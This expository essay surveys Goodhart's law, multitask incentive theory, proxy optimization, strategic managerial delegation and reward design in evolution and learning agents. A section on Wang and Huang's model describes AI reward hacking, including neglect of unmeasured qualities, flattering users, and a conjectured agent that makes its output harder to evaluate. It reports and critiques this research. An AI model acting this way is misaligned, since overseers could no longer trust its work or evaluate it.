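Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy weakens its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that several often operate together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a high score usually reflects some luck as well as merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so a scout told to sign the tallest players will sign some who play worse than their height suggests. If a score is the sum of ability and random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, a player who scores 40 points above average is likely to be only 20 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any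 inexact measure. It is also the mildest form of Goodhart's law, since players with higher scores are still better on average, and a club that expects them to be only half as far above average as their scores will not be disappointed. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when a measure occasionally has enormous errors, the very highest scores can go with worse results.

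In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a landowner whose records show that yields rise with fertilizer might pay a farm manager by the ton applied. But the records cover only modest doses, and doses several times larger damage the crop. Sometimes the principal has fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to a curved relationship. In other cases the relationship changes at some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp and ordinary cases give no sign of it.

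Causal Goodhart arises when acting on a proxy changes its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a builder who puts windmills wherever the wind is strongest. Enough windmills in one place slow the wind there. The builder's measurements were accurate and correctly understood, but they were taken before the windmills were built. The same problem can affect the length of an AI system's answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings, may learn to give longer answers higher scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that selecting for a high score then yields longer answers that are no better.

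The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered a reward for each dead rat and later one cent for each rat's tail. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, recount that residents delivered thousands of tails. Tailless rats began to appear around the city, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. When the program ended, the farmers released their rats and the rat population surged. The reward gave these residents their motive, but Manheim and Garrabrant also describe agents that already have a goal and exploit a measure because they know the principal will rely on it.

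A correction that works for one mechanism may be useless for another. Discounting high scores would have helped the administration account for some of the tails being misleading, but would not have stopped anyone from breeding rats.

### When pay covers only some of the tasks

The four variants explain why a proxy fails, but not which tasks an agent will neglect or how much effort it will shift away from them. Holmström and Paul Milgrom addressed that problem in 1991. In their model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, and the principal pays a fixed wage plus bonuses on whatever it can measure. The agent minds how much it works in total but may not care which tasks it works on.

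A teacher who finds drilling pupils for a test and encouraging their curiosity equally tiring has reason to spend every working hour on drilling if there is even a small bonus for test scores. If the school wants both, it may do best to pay a flat salary and rely on the teacher's willingness to do a normal day's work. More generally, Holmström and Milgrom found that a principal should weaken the incentive for a measurable task when other tasks that compete for the agent's attention are hard to measure. A larger bonus can increase the distortion when it covers only part of what the principal wants, whereas a larger stake in the firm's profit always reduced it in the earlier example of the empire-building manager.

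In 1992, George Baker asked what makes a performance measure suitable for incentive pay. That depends on whether extra effort raises the measure when and where it also raises the principal's value. A measure can track that value closely on average and still be a poor choice.

Baker later expressed this as an angle. Suppose that two tasks are equally valuable, that the cost of each is half the square of the effort, and that the measure gives the first task a weight of 1 and the second a weight of m. The agent divides its effort in the ratio 1 to m, while the best ratio is 1 to 1. If the principal sets the bonus as well as possible, and risk plays no role, the share of the attainable net value that it secures is

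(1 + m)² / 2(1 + m²),

which is the square of the cosine of the angle between the directions (1, m) and (1, 1). A measure that ignores the second task secures 50%. One that gives it half of its proper weight secures 90%. A crude measure of a neglected task may therefore be worth a good deal more than a refined measure of a task that already earns a bonus.

### Wang and Huang's model of AI agents

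Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting gaps in the evaluation instead of doing what the principal wants. In their model, an agent's output has N qualities, of which the evaluation covers only K. The agent has a fixed budget of effort and behaves as if it gave each quality an effective weight. If w is the principal's weight on a quality and r the reward's weight on it, the effective weight is

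λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one.

The number λ is the alignment gap. The agent has fully adopted the principal's objective when λ is 0, and would care only about the reward if λ were 1.

Take two qualities that the principal values equally, with a weight of 1 each. Effort e on either one produces 2√e of it, and the agent has 10 units of effort. Only the first quality earns a reward, with a weight of 2, and the alignment gap is 0.5. The effective weights are then

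0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 for the first quality, and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the second.

One more unit of effort on a quality adds 1/√e to it. The agent shifts effort until it values the last unit equally in both places:

1.5/√e₁ = 0.5/√e₂, so √e₁ = 3√e₂ and e₁ = 9e₂.

The agent therefore puts 9 units into the first quality and 1 into the second, which produces 6 + 2 = 8 units of value. An even split would have produced about 4.47 units of value from each, or 8.94 in total. The principal gets too much of the first quality and far too little of the second, and loses 10.6% of the attainable value.

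Because its effort budget is fixed, this agent can misdirect its effort but can't overwork. If it could choose how much to do, and correctly counted each unit of effort as a loss of 1, it would put 2.25 units into the first quality and 0.25 into the second, which nobody measures. The best choice would be 1 unit of each, so the agent would do too much in total, 2.5 units instead of 2, while still neglecting the second quality.

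Wang and Huang prove that any unmeasured quality gets less effort than it should as long as the agent gives every quality some effort. With a fixed budget, only relative weights matter, and the unmeasured qualities always have the lowest ratio of effective weight to true weight, which Wang and Huang call the distortion index. In the example, the index is 1.5 for the first quality and 0.5 for the second. Because engineers can inspect a reward model, Wang and Huang propose calculating the index before releasing a system to predict which qualities will get too little effort. For example, if human raters struggle to tell pleasing falsehoods from unwelcome truths, the reward will overweight the user's satisfaction relative to accuracy, and Wang and Huang's model predicts that the system will flatter users.

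Their rule for reading the index is wrong, however. It predicts that the agent will put too much effort into a measured quality whenever the index is above 1 and too little whenever it is below 1. If the reward weight in the example were 0.5 instead of 2, the index would be 0.75 for the first quality and still 0.5 for the second. The agent would put about 6.9 units into the first quality, well above the best amount of 5, even though its index is below 1. An index is informative only when compared with the indexes of the other qualities. Calculating it also requires the principal's weights on everything, including the unmeasured qualities, and a principal who knew all of those weights would already have solved part of the problem.

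### Whether the axioms are undeniable

Wang and Huang derive their results from five axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny: output has several qualities, an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the output, agents respond to evaluation, their resources are finite, and tools interact. But the distortion in their model comes from a further assumption, that the reward gives some qualities no weight at all. This is realistic for most rewards, but it does not follow from the evaluation having fewer dimensions. In the example, a single score that added up both qualities would have only one dimension, yet an agent that maximized it would split its effort 5 to 5. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang say that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction, but that is enough if the direction is the right one.

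The model also assumes that each quality requires separate effort. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the same effort can sometimes improve both a measured and an unmeasured quality, as when careful reasoning improves accuracy and coherence together. They expect this overlap to reduce the neglect of unmeasured qualities but not eliminate it.

The axiom about tools supports the paper's most alarming claim, that reward hacking grows without bound as AI agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, whether the agent uses it properly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 100 tools bring 5,050. An evaluation team that can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and about 10% with 100.

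This calculation assumes that the share of tool pairs that interact stays constant as the number of tools grows. If each tool interacts with only a few others, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and evaluators can keep up. Low coverage also does not necessarily mean a large loss. The table extends the two-quality example to many equally valuable qualities. In the middle column, every measured quality has a reward weight of 2. In the right-hand column, the reward weights add up to the total true weight, so each weight rises as coverage falls.

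| Share of qualities measured | Value lost, reward weight of 2 each | Value lost, constant total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 25% | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 80.3% |

With a constant reward for each measured quality, the loss peaks at 25% coverage and then shrinks as coverage falls further, because a few modest rewards draw little effort away from everything else. The loss approaches 100% only if the reward for the whole job is concentrated on the few measured qualities. That is arguably the usual case when developers train an agent on whether it passed a final test, so Wang and Huang may well be right about such agents, but their proof does not establish their claim in general. They suggest giving the same model more tools and checking whether its unmeasured work deteriorates, but do not report doing so.

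Wang and Huang also conjecture that, besides neglecting what nobody measures, an agent beyond some level of capability would spend part of its effort making its output harder to evaluate. Further gains in capability could then leave the principal worse off. They offer only a partial analysis in support and describe the assumptions behind it as plausible but not undeniable.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

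The agent in the two-quality example still puts some effort into the unmeasured quality, because it partly shares the principal's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a robot that optimizes only a proxy for a person's utility. They describe the world by attributes that the person values, such as income, health and free time, and the person's utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so more of any attribute leaves less for the rest, and each attribute has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving it as far as resources allow.

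If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. If one stayed above its bound, the robot could still raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 18, and it maximizes a proxy, revenue plus engagement. As it shifts resources toward these two, utility rises until all four attributes equal 5 and utility is at its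 maximum of 20. The system continues because the proxy can still increase, and it stops when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

The loss ends there because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second, called compactness, is roughly that someone who keeps changing the world in any one direction must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than a utility level chosen beforehand, however low. This holds, for example, when each additional unit of every attribute adds steadily less value for the resources it uses, and eventually almost none.

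A two-attribute case from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the mechanism. Let utility be x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and let the limit on resources be

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

In the best feasible state, happiness (x) and beauty (y) are each about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone and y can't go below 0, optimization ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If y could go down to −10, the robot would take it there, although this would raise x by only 0.07 and reduce utility to about −5.7. With a lower bound of −100, utility would fall to about −96. The robot would give up any amount of beauty for any gain in happiness, because beauty has no weight in its objective.

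The result depends on the assumption that every attribute always uses up resources. Sometimes an omitted attribute helps to raise the proxy. Rested workers make fewer mistakes, so an employer that maximizes only output still has a reason to let them sleep. It will give them the amount of rest that is best for output, which is probably less than they would choose but well above the minimum. Leaving an attribute out of the objective is most dangerous when more of it would not raise the proxy.

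### What the remedies require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider three remedies. The simplest requires the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. The proxy can then no longer improve at the expense of those attributes, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But the robot has to protect a presumably long list of attributes that nobody has specified, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

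Another remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, revision offers no guarantee, since the robot could destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain before the next revision. The only safe policy in that case is to switch it off at once. Revision can work if the robot gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so helps the proxy. The person should then put into the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, because the system has little of either. As long as the robot moves slowly compared with the revisions, each step is an improvement. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the system.

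Combining the two reaches the best possible state. At each revision, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. Every version with revisions assumes that the robot lets people change its objective.

Neth objects that to find the most sensitive attributes, the person must be able to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers a more modest rule: optimize the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and look for a better proxy. This rule does not guarantee an optimum, and it requires only a sense of whether life is improving. Even that can be hard to judge, because harm may appear late or have an unrelated cause.

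### When omission leaves the principal worse off

Neth accepts that omitted attributes fall to their minimum but thinks compactness is the wrong test of whether this does harm. In the example of happiness and beauty, which satisfies the condition, if the world starts with 2 of each, for a utility of 4, maximizing happiness alone raises utility to about 4.25. The principal ends up better off because the lower bound on beauty limits the loss. The theorem implies that a low enough bound would have produced a disaster, but it doesn't help determine whether the actual bound is that low.

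In another way, the condition is too strict, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. We can rescale the utility in the example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks the states. The robot still behaves the same way and makes the same states worse, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state contains more than the minimum of at least one omitted attribute. Optimizing the proxy then can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Neither condition depends on how one scales utility, and Minimal Balance doesn't require a complete ranking of the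 states.

| Starting point (happiness, beauty) | Utility at start | Utility after optimizing happiness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | holds | fails |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | holds | holds |

From either starting point, the principal ends up about 2.4 below the best feasible utility. Neth calls this the ideal proxy loss, and it is the most utility the principal should give up to discover and maximize the true objective instead. Compared with the status quo, the principal loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) but gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2). A principal in a poor situation may therefore reasonably let an agent optimize a crude proxy, even if the same proxy would leave a principal in a good situation much worse off.

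Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it is the assumption that losing the omitted attribute would be worse than the status quo. It is useful because it identifies what people should argue about. Whether a publication target will harm a department, for example, depends on whether the department would be worse off than today if its papers had no significance at all, however many it published. Neth also stresses that these results concern only where optimization ends. They don't establish how soon things turn bad, and a principal may gain for a long time first.

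### One mechanism in firms, brains and ecosystems

John and colleagues think the same process, which they call proxy failure, operates far beyond contracts and computers. A regulator, which may be a government, a market, an animal or a system in the brain, has a goal and rewards or selects agents by a proxy for it. This creates a pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal unless something counteracts it. The failure can be partial, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

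Examples of optimizing a flawed objective include the US military's use of body counts to measure success in Vietnam, and schools that teach to the test. In some mammals and plants, the parent appears to select among embryos by a chemical signal of quality, which favors embryos that signal strongly whether or not they are healthy. In the brain, bursts of dopamine act as a learning signal, and addictive drugs can trigger that signal without the benefit it normally indicates.

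The theory is so broad that it is hard to test. A proxy that drifts away from its goal counts as confirmation, but one that stays accurate need not count against the theory, because other forces may be counteracting the pressure to drift. To predict which proxies will fail, one would have to measure those forces separately in each case.

The journal published twenty commentaries with the paper. One commentator asked whose failure it is, since an addict's drug use conflicts with the person's long-term plans but the dopamine system is working as usual, and a willing addict might not see a failure at all. Another objected to treating natural selection like a person choosing steps toward a goal, since selection only eliminates what does badly and can't design or repair a proxy. Both objections cast doubt on whether a rat bounty and an embryo's signal are the same phenomenon or are only described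 in the same terms. Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) replied in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* that the range of commentaries had confirmed their main claim, and suggested a new field called "proxynomics".

A further reply was that the two parties differ in skill. Suppose a salesperson earns 10% on the first million dollars of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second and 20% on anything above that. Sales of $4 million spread evenly over the year earn a commission of $400,000. If the salesperson arranges for every deal to close in the same quarter, the commission is $650,000, although the firm has sold no more. The firm can close this loophole, but it employs the salesperson for knowing the customers and the market better than it does, and that knowledge also helps the salesperson find the next one.

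One commentator defended imperfect proxies on the grounds that some goals are so demanding that a society would become inhuman if it pursued them faithfully. A loose proxy lets people live with such a goal without fully carrying it out, so the gap between the proxy and the goal protects people whom a perfect measure would have harmed.

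## The view that a distorted objective can serve the delegator

Economists have found several situations in which a principal does better with an agent whose objective differs from its own. The agency view and the Goodhart view both treat such a difference as harmful to the principal, which suggests that a principal able to choose the agent's objective, by writing a contract, deciding whom to hire or building the agent, should match it to its own. But a different objective can make a rival back down, compensate for a bad measure, or help a limited agent do better by the principal's own standard. Thomas Schelling gave an early example in 1960. Extortionists send sadists to collect because victims believe a sadist will carry out a threat even when the employer might find it unprofitable.

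### Overproducing to make a rival cut back

John Vickers and Chaim Fershtman each applied this idea to competing firms in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study owners who care only about profit and who decide how to pay their managers. The managers, who know each other's contracts, then choose how much to produce. Each manager maximizes

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue,

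where the owner sets α. A manager with α = 1 wants what the owner wants. Revenue ignores production costs, so a manager with a lower α counts only the fraction α of those costs, like the earlier agent that saw only half the cost of advertising.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 6 to make, and the price is 18 − Q, where Q is their total output. The profit per unit is then 12 − Q. If its rival makes q units, a firm maximizes its profit by making (12 − q)/2. If both managers do this, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16.

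Now one owner sets α at 0.5, so its manager counts only 3 of the 6 that each unit costs. This manager will produce more than before at any level of rival output, and the rival's manager knows this and cuts back. The first firm ends up producing 6 units and the second produces 3. The price exceeds the unit cost by 3, so the first owner earns 18 and the second earns 9.

A manager who maximized profit could not have achieved this. With the rival at 3 units, the most profitable output is 4.5, which would earn 20.25, so producing 6 units costs the owner 2.25, an ordinary agency loss. But the rival makes only 3 units because it expects the overproduction, and its cut from 4 units to 3 is worth 4.25 to the owner, for a net gain of 2.

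The second owner can do the same. If each owner picks the best α given the other's choice, both pick 0.6.

| How the owners pay | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both reward only profit | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Only the first also rewards sales | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both also reward sales | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Both owners are now worse off than when they rewarded only profit, but if just one owner went back to rewarding only profit, that owner would earn even less, 10.24. Buyers benefit because total output rises from 8 units to 9.6 and the price falls by 1.6. In this example, buyers gain more than the owners lose.

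### When the commitment works

A distorted objective can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it. If the first owner secretly set α at 0.5, the rival would still make 4 units, the owner's manager would make 5.5, and the owner would earn 13.75 instead of 16. The contract must also be hard to change, because an owner whose rival has already cut back would want to secretly restore the ordinary incentive. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners seldom alter contracts and that managers learn one another's incentives over time.

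The rival's manager must also be free to react. If an owner orders a manager to make exactly 4 units, the other owner gains nothing from overproduction. Fershtman and Judd think that owners rarely want such a contract, since they hire managers partly to respond to changes in demand that the owners can't see. But this discretion also lets a rival's owner influence how much the manager produces.

A monopolist has no rival to influence, and a firm with very many rivals can barely influence any of them. In the example with two firms, each manager behaves as if each unit cost 2.4 less to produce than it does. The figure is about 1.1 with ten firms and about 0.24 with fifty.

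If firms compete by setting prices for somewhat different products, owners want the opposite distortion. A firm that raises its price encourages its rival to do the same, so each owner gains from a manager who is reluctant to sell. Suppose each firm sells 12 units, minus twice its own markup over cost, plus its rival's markup. Managers who maximize profit set markups of 4 and earn 32 for each firm. If each owner instead sets the penalty on sales that is best for it, markups rise to about 4.36 and profits to about 33.3, at the buyers' expense. Sklivas (1987) also concluded that delegation makes firms that choose quantities behave more like perfect competitors and firms that choose prices behave more like a cartel.

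Other details of the model matter too. In Mujumdar and Pal's *Strategic Managerial Incentives in a Two Period Cournot Duopoly*, firms produce in two periods. If costs stay level or fall moderately, one owner may reward profit while the other rewards sales, and the manager who maximizes profit may take the lead and earn more. According to *Managerial Delegation Theory Revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini, 2017), the standard results may also fail when owners must negotiate pay with their managers.

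*Executive compensation in oligopolies* (Chopin, 2000), an early test of the theory, failed to confirm its predictions. Better evidence comes from a rule that forced American public companies to disclose the details of executive pay from 2006 and 2007. *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (Bloomfield, 2018) examined industries in which a firm's aggressive behavior makes its rivals hold back. About 10% of firms in these industries adopted revenue-based pay for the first time in their first year under the rule. The figure was above 15% among firms with larger market shares and below 7% among the rest, as one would expect if only large firms can influence their rivals. Bloomfield found no such pattern in industries where rivals respond aggressively.

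Firms also spent about 5% more on production after adopting revenue-based pay. Once the rule was in force, firms whose rivals relied more heavily on such pay spent less on production, by 2.6% for a typical difference in the rivals' pay. There was no sign of this pattern before the rule. The timing is hard to explain by the ordinary need to motivate managers, which disclosure should not have changed. However, it is difficult to sort industries by how their firms compete, and evidence that firms adopted such contracts does not show that their owners profited.

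### Hiring a manager who is biased toward what is hard to measure

A distorted objective can also help a principal that has no rivals. In the multitask model, a principal that can measure only some of an agent's tasks well should pay weak bonuses. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) and *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) instead suggest hiring someone who cares more than the principal does about the badly measured task, so that the principal can pay strong bonuses on the well-measured one.

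Their model applies, for example, to a hospital manager who divides resources between treatment and prevention. Only the manager knows how much good more money would do in each area this year. The board wants the manager to use that knowledge, and a bonus encourages this if the measure behind it follows real results. If the measure is poor, the manager will instead move money to wherever it improves the figures. The share that goes to prevention is

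a = m + (b₁p₁ − b₂p₂)/c.

Here m is the share the manager would choose without bonuses, c is the manager's reluctance to depart from m, and b₁ and b₂ are the bonus rates for prevention and treatment. The terms p₁ and p₂, which average 1, describe how strongly resources raise each measure this year.

Suppose the board would split resources equally without further information. The measure of treatment correlates with real results at 0.9, and the measure of prevention at only 0.1. Every other parameter equals 1. The papers' formulas then give the best contract for each kind of manager.

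| | Manager who agrees with the board | Best biased manager |
|---|---|---|
| Share the manager prefers to spend on prevention | 50% | 70% |
| Bonus rate for treatment | 0.317 | 0.350 |
| Bonus rate for prevention | 0.183 | 0.150 |
| Average share spent on prevention | 37% | 50% |
| Gain compared with an aligned manager on a fixed salary | 0.152 | 0.165 |

The board pays the aligned manager more for treatment than for prevention because the treatment measure is better, so the hospital spends too little on prevention. Raising the bonus for prevention would mostly encourage the manager to improve a nearly meaningless figure. A manager biased toward prevention offsets the effect of the higher bonus for treatment, so on average the hospital doesn't spend too much on either activity. The biased manager also responds more strongly to useful information about treatment.

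In this example the bias increases the gain from bonuses by about 9%, which is modest considering how unequal the measures are. A manager with more than twice the best bias, who preferred to spend over 90% on prevention, would be worse for the hospital than one who agreed with the board. The bias also helps only if the manager receives bonuses, because a biased manager on a fixed salary would spend 70% on prevention.

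Chaigneau and Sahuguet list cases in which an aligned manager is best. Bias doesn't help if the manager knows nothing that the board doesn't, or if the two measures are equally good, whether both are worthless, poor or perfect. The board also doesn't need a biased manager if one measure reveals exactly how the manager divided the resources, because it can then use that measure to correct the division directly. An organization that can split the work may prefer to give the tasks to different people. The model is meant for jobs such as a chief executive's, in which one person has to make the trade-off.

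Both papers use the theory to explain why organizations with a social mission often pay for financial results. Hospitals, for instance, tie their chief executives' pay mainly to financial performance rather than quality. Critics take such contracts as evidence that the organization isn't sincere about its mission. Chaigneau and colleagues reply that an organization may pursue its mission by hiring a mission-driven manager, and may then need financial bonuses to keep that manager from putting too much weight on the mission. An insincere organization would write similar contracts, so the contracts alone can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be whether organizations hire managers who are less mission-driven when the measurement of their mission improves, as the theory predicts. The two papers use the same core model, so their agreement is not independent support for it.

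### Natural selection as a designer

Several economists have treated natural selection as a principal and a person as its agent. Unlike a hospital board, this principal can't tell its agent what it wants. The
comparison is a metaphor, but people whose feelings led them to leave more descendants passed those feelings on, so human feelings may resemble those that a principal interested only in reproduction would have chosen.

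Such a principal could not simply tell people to have as many descendants as possible. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) explains that nobody can work out how every action affects reproduction, and that births are too rare to teach people which of their choices were good. Inherited instructions could not cover every choice either, because the choices change faster than genes do. No gene specifies eating a drive-through breakfast, for example, but inherited hunger makes eating one rewarding. Feelings therefore reward intermediate results, such as food and status, and people choose how to achieve them.

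In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) ask how happiness should depend on such results if the brain can produce only so much happiness or misery, and if people can't tell two options apart when they expect nearly the same happiness from each.

Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 1 and that a forager notices differences of at least 0.05. If happiness rises evenly as the day's harvest goes from 0 to 100 pounds of fruit, the smallest noticeable difference is 5 pounds. On a day when every route would yield between 48 and 52 pounds, the forager can't tell the best route from the worst. If happiness instead rose from 0 to 1 between 45 and 55 pounds, the forager would notice a difference of half a pound. But in a season when every route yields about 80 pounds, they would all bring maximum happiness, so the range has to shift as the available yields change.

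In Rayo and Becker's model, the best scale is as narrow as possible, so happiness jumps from its minimum to its maximum at a single benchmark. As errors of perception become very small, the benchmark approaches the average harvest from the best available choice. Luck also affects the harvest, so a better choice still improves the forager's chance of reaching the benchmark.

The best benchmark uses everything that helps predict how well the person should do. If good conditions tend to last, yesterday's harvest is informative, and the person gets used to what he or she has. If neighbors share the same weather, their harvests are informative too, and the person compares his or her harvest with theirs. When both are true, the benchmark in one of Rayo and Becker's examples is the person's last harvest plus the change in the neighbors' average. Someone who gathered 50 pounds yesterday, while the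 neighbors went from 60 to 66, needs 56 pounds to be happy today. If the neighbors then stay at 66, their success no longer raises the benchmark. Because the benchmark includes everything predictable, only luck makes a person happy or unhappy, and expected happiness is the same in every period, however large the earlier harvests were.

A person built this way would never stay satisfied for long, but would not gather too much by the designer's standard. In the model, each choice maximizes the expected harvest, and the designer always prefers a larger harvest.

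The arrangement can fail if people understand how it works, because someone who knows that a big harvest today will raise tomorrow's benchmark may decide to gather less. Rayo and Becker point out that people usually underestimate how much they will adapt, which would preserve the incentive. Gathering less would also be pointless if the benchmark depended on what people could have gathered rather than on what they actually gathered.

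### Why choices overrate the enjoyment they bring

Robson and Samuelson explain this underestimate as a further product of natural selection. They start from a finding by the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman that people expect to be much happier living in California, mainly because of the weather, although Californians are no happier than anyone else. Psychologists therefore distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which the person feels afterwards.

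The model keeps Rayo and Becker's two limits and adds a second choice. Suppose the best plan yields 60 in the first stage and 40 in the second, on average. Before the first choice, the benchmark for the total is 100. The first stage goes well and yields 75, so likely totals now lie around 115. Feelings can guide the second choice effectively only if the benchmark rises to about 115. If the second stage then yields 35, the total is 110, which the person experiences as a failure because it is below the new benchmark, even though it exceeds the original one.

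People expect good outcomes to feel better than they will and bad outcomes to feel worse, because the benchmark moves toward whatever has already happened.

Natural selection might have been expected to favor people who foresee this. Robson and Samuelson show why it might not. In one version of the model, a person who foresaw the new benchmark would expect a 50% chance of reaching it after any first choice, good or bad, and would have no reason to choose well. In another of their examples, the person decides how much to invest in the first stage for a benefit in the second. If first-stage results carry over fully, an investment of x between 0 and 1 adds

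2x − 2x²

to total reproductive success. Someone who doesn't foresee the new benchmark invests 0.5, the best amount, for a total of 0.5. Someone who does foresee it ignores the cost, because the benchmark will drop to match, and invests the full 1 for a total of 0. In that case the accurate forecast leads to overwork and the mistaken one prevents it.

A buyer who enjoys a new car less than expected has therefore not necessarily made a mistake by the designer's standard. As long as perceptual errors are small, choices in the model come close to maximizing reproductive success. If people instead chose by the enjoyment they would actually feel, they could only reduce that success, although Robson and Samuelson add that people have no obligation to pursue it.

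### Learning agents with aspirations

In both of these models the agent already knows what its options lead to. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated agents that must learn this by trial and error. They used the optimal reward framework, a machine learning method that separates the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the subjective reward, which the agent receives and learns from. The designer tries many subjective rewards and keeps the one whose agent collects the most objective reward over its lifetime.

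The subjective reward in these simulations was

w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the objective reward for a step, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer supplies. The second term compares the reward with the agent's expectations, and the third compares it with the aspiration. A standard agent has only the first term. Dubey and colleagues searched 1,330 combinations of weights, together with different aspiration levels, and reported the best agent of each type.

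Most of the agents lived on a 7-by-7 grid with walls. One square held food, which gave a reward of 1 for every step the agent spent there. Poison squares gave a reward of −1, and the agent could get stuck in others. The agents kept a running estimate of the value of each action in each square. They usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. In a simpler task, agents repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain payoffs. The table gives the average objective reward per lifetime. Lifetimes differ in length, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

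| Task | Standard agent | Fixed aspiration only | Best agent with an aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 2,097 | 2,097 |
| Grid, agent lands in a random square after each find | 383 | 772 | 772 |
| Grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 2,846 (also uses expectations) |
| Ten options, stable payoffs | 4,384 | 4,649 | 4,796 (rising aspiration) |
| Ten options, nearly equal payoffs | 4,792 | 4,786 | 4,791 (rising aspiration) |
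| Ten options, one sudden change | 4,191 | 4,561 | 4,561 |
| Ten options, constant change | 32,220 | 30,880 | 34,609 (rising aspiration) |

A row of four squares with food in the last one shows where the advantage comes from. The standard agent gets 0 in both the first and second squares, so it has no reason to prefer a new square to an old one and wanders at random. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 receives −0.95 in the first square, so it comes to value that square less than the next one, which it still values at 0. It therefore moves on and reaches the food quickly. There it receives 0.05 and stays.

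The aspiration also helps when the food moves. By then a standard agent may value the old spot at close to 100, because it expects to collect 1 at every future step, and it unlearns this slowly. The agent with the aspiration values the spot at 5 at most and now receives −0.95 each time it visits the empty square, so it soon leaves. Adding expectations lowers the value to about 1, and the agent leaves even sooner.

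In these tasks, a fixed aspiration subtracts the same amount from the reward at every step. This leaves the ranking of complete strategies unchanged, so the aspiration isn't strictly a distorted objective. An agent that had finished learning with it would behave just like a standard one, so the benefit comes entirely from how the agent explores while learning. The expectations term does change the ranking, because an agent that has finished learning with it gives less weight to distant rewards.

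The benefit also depends on how poorly the standard agent explores. In the task with stable payoffs, Dubey and colleagues included an established method that favors options the agent is still uncertain about. It collected 4,876, more than any agent with an aspiration. A designer who can improve how the agent explores may therefore have little need to alter its rewards.

### When high aspirations do harm

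If the aspiration is too low, the agent treats empty squares as good enough. If it is too high, every square looks bad, including the one with the food, and the agent may settle into a poor routine. The best level varied widely between tasks, from 0.9 when the agent could stay at the food, to 0.05 when finding food sent it to a random square, to 0.001 for agents that used only comparison on a larger 13 by 13 grid, where food was harder to reach.

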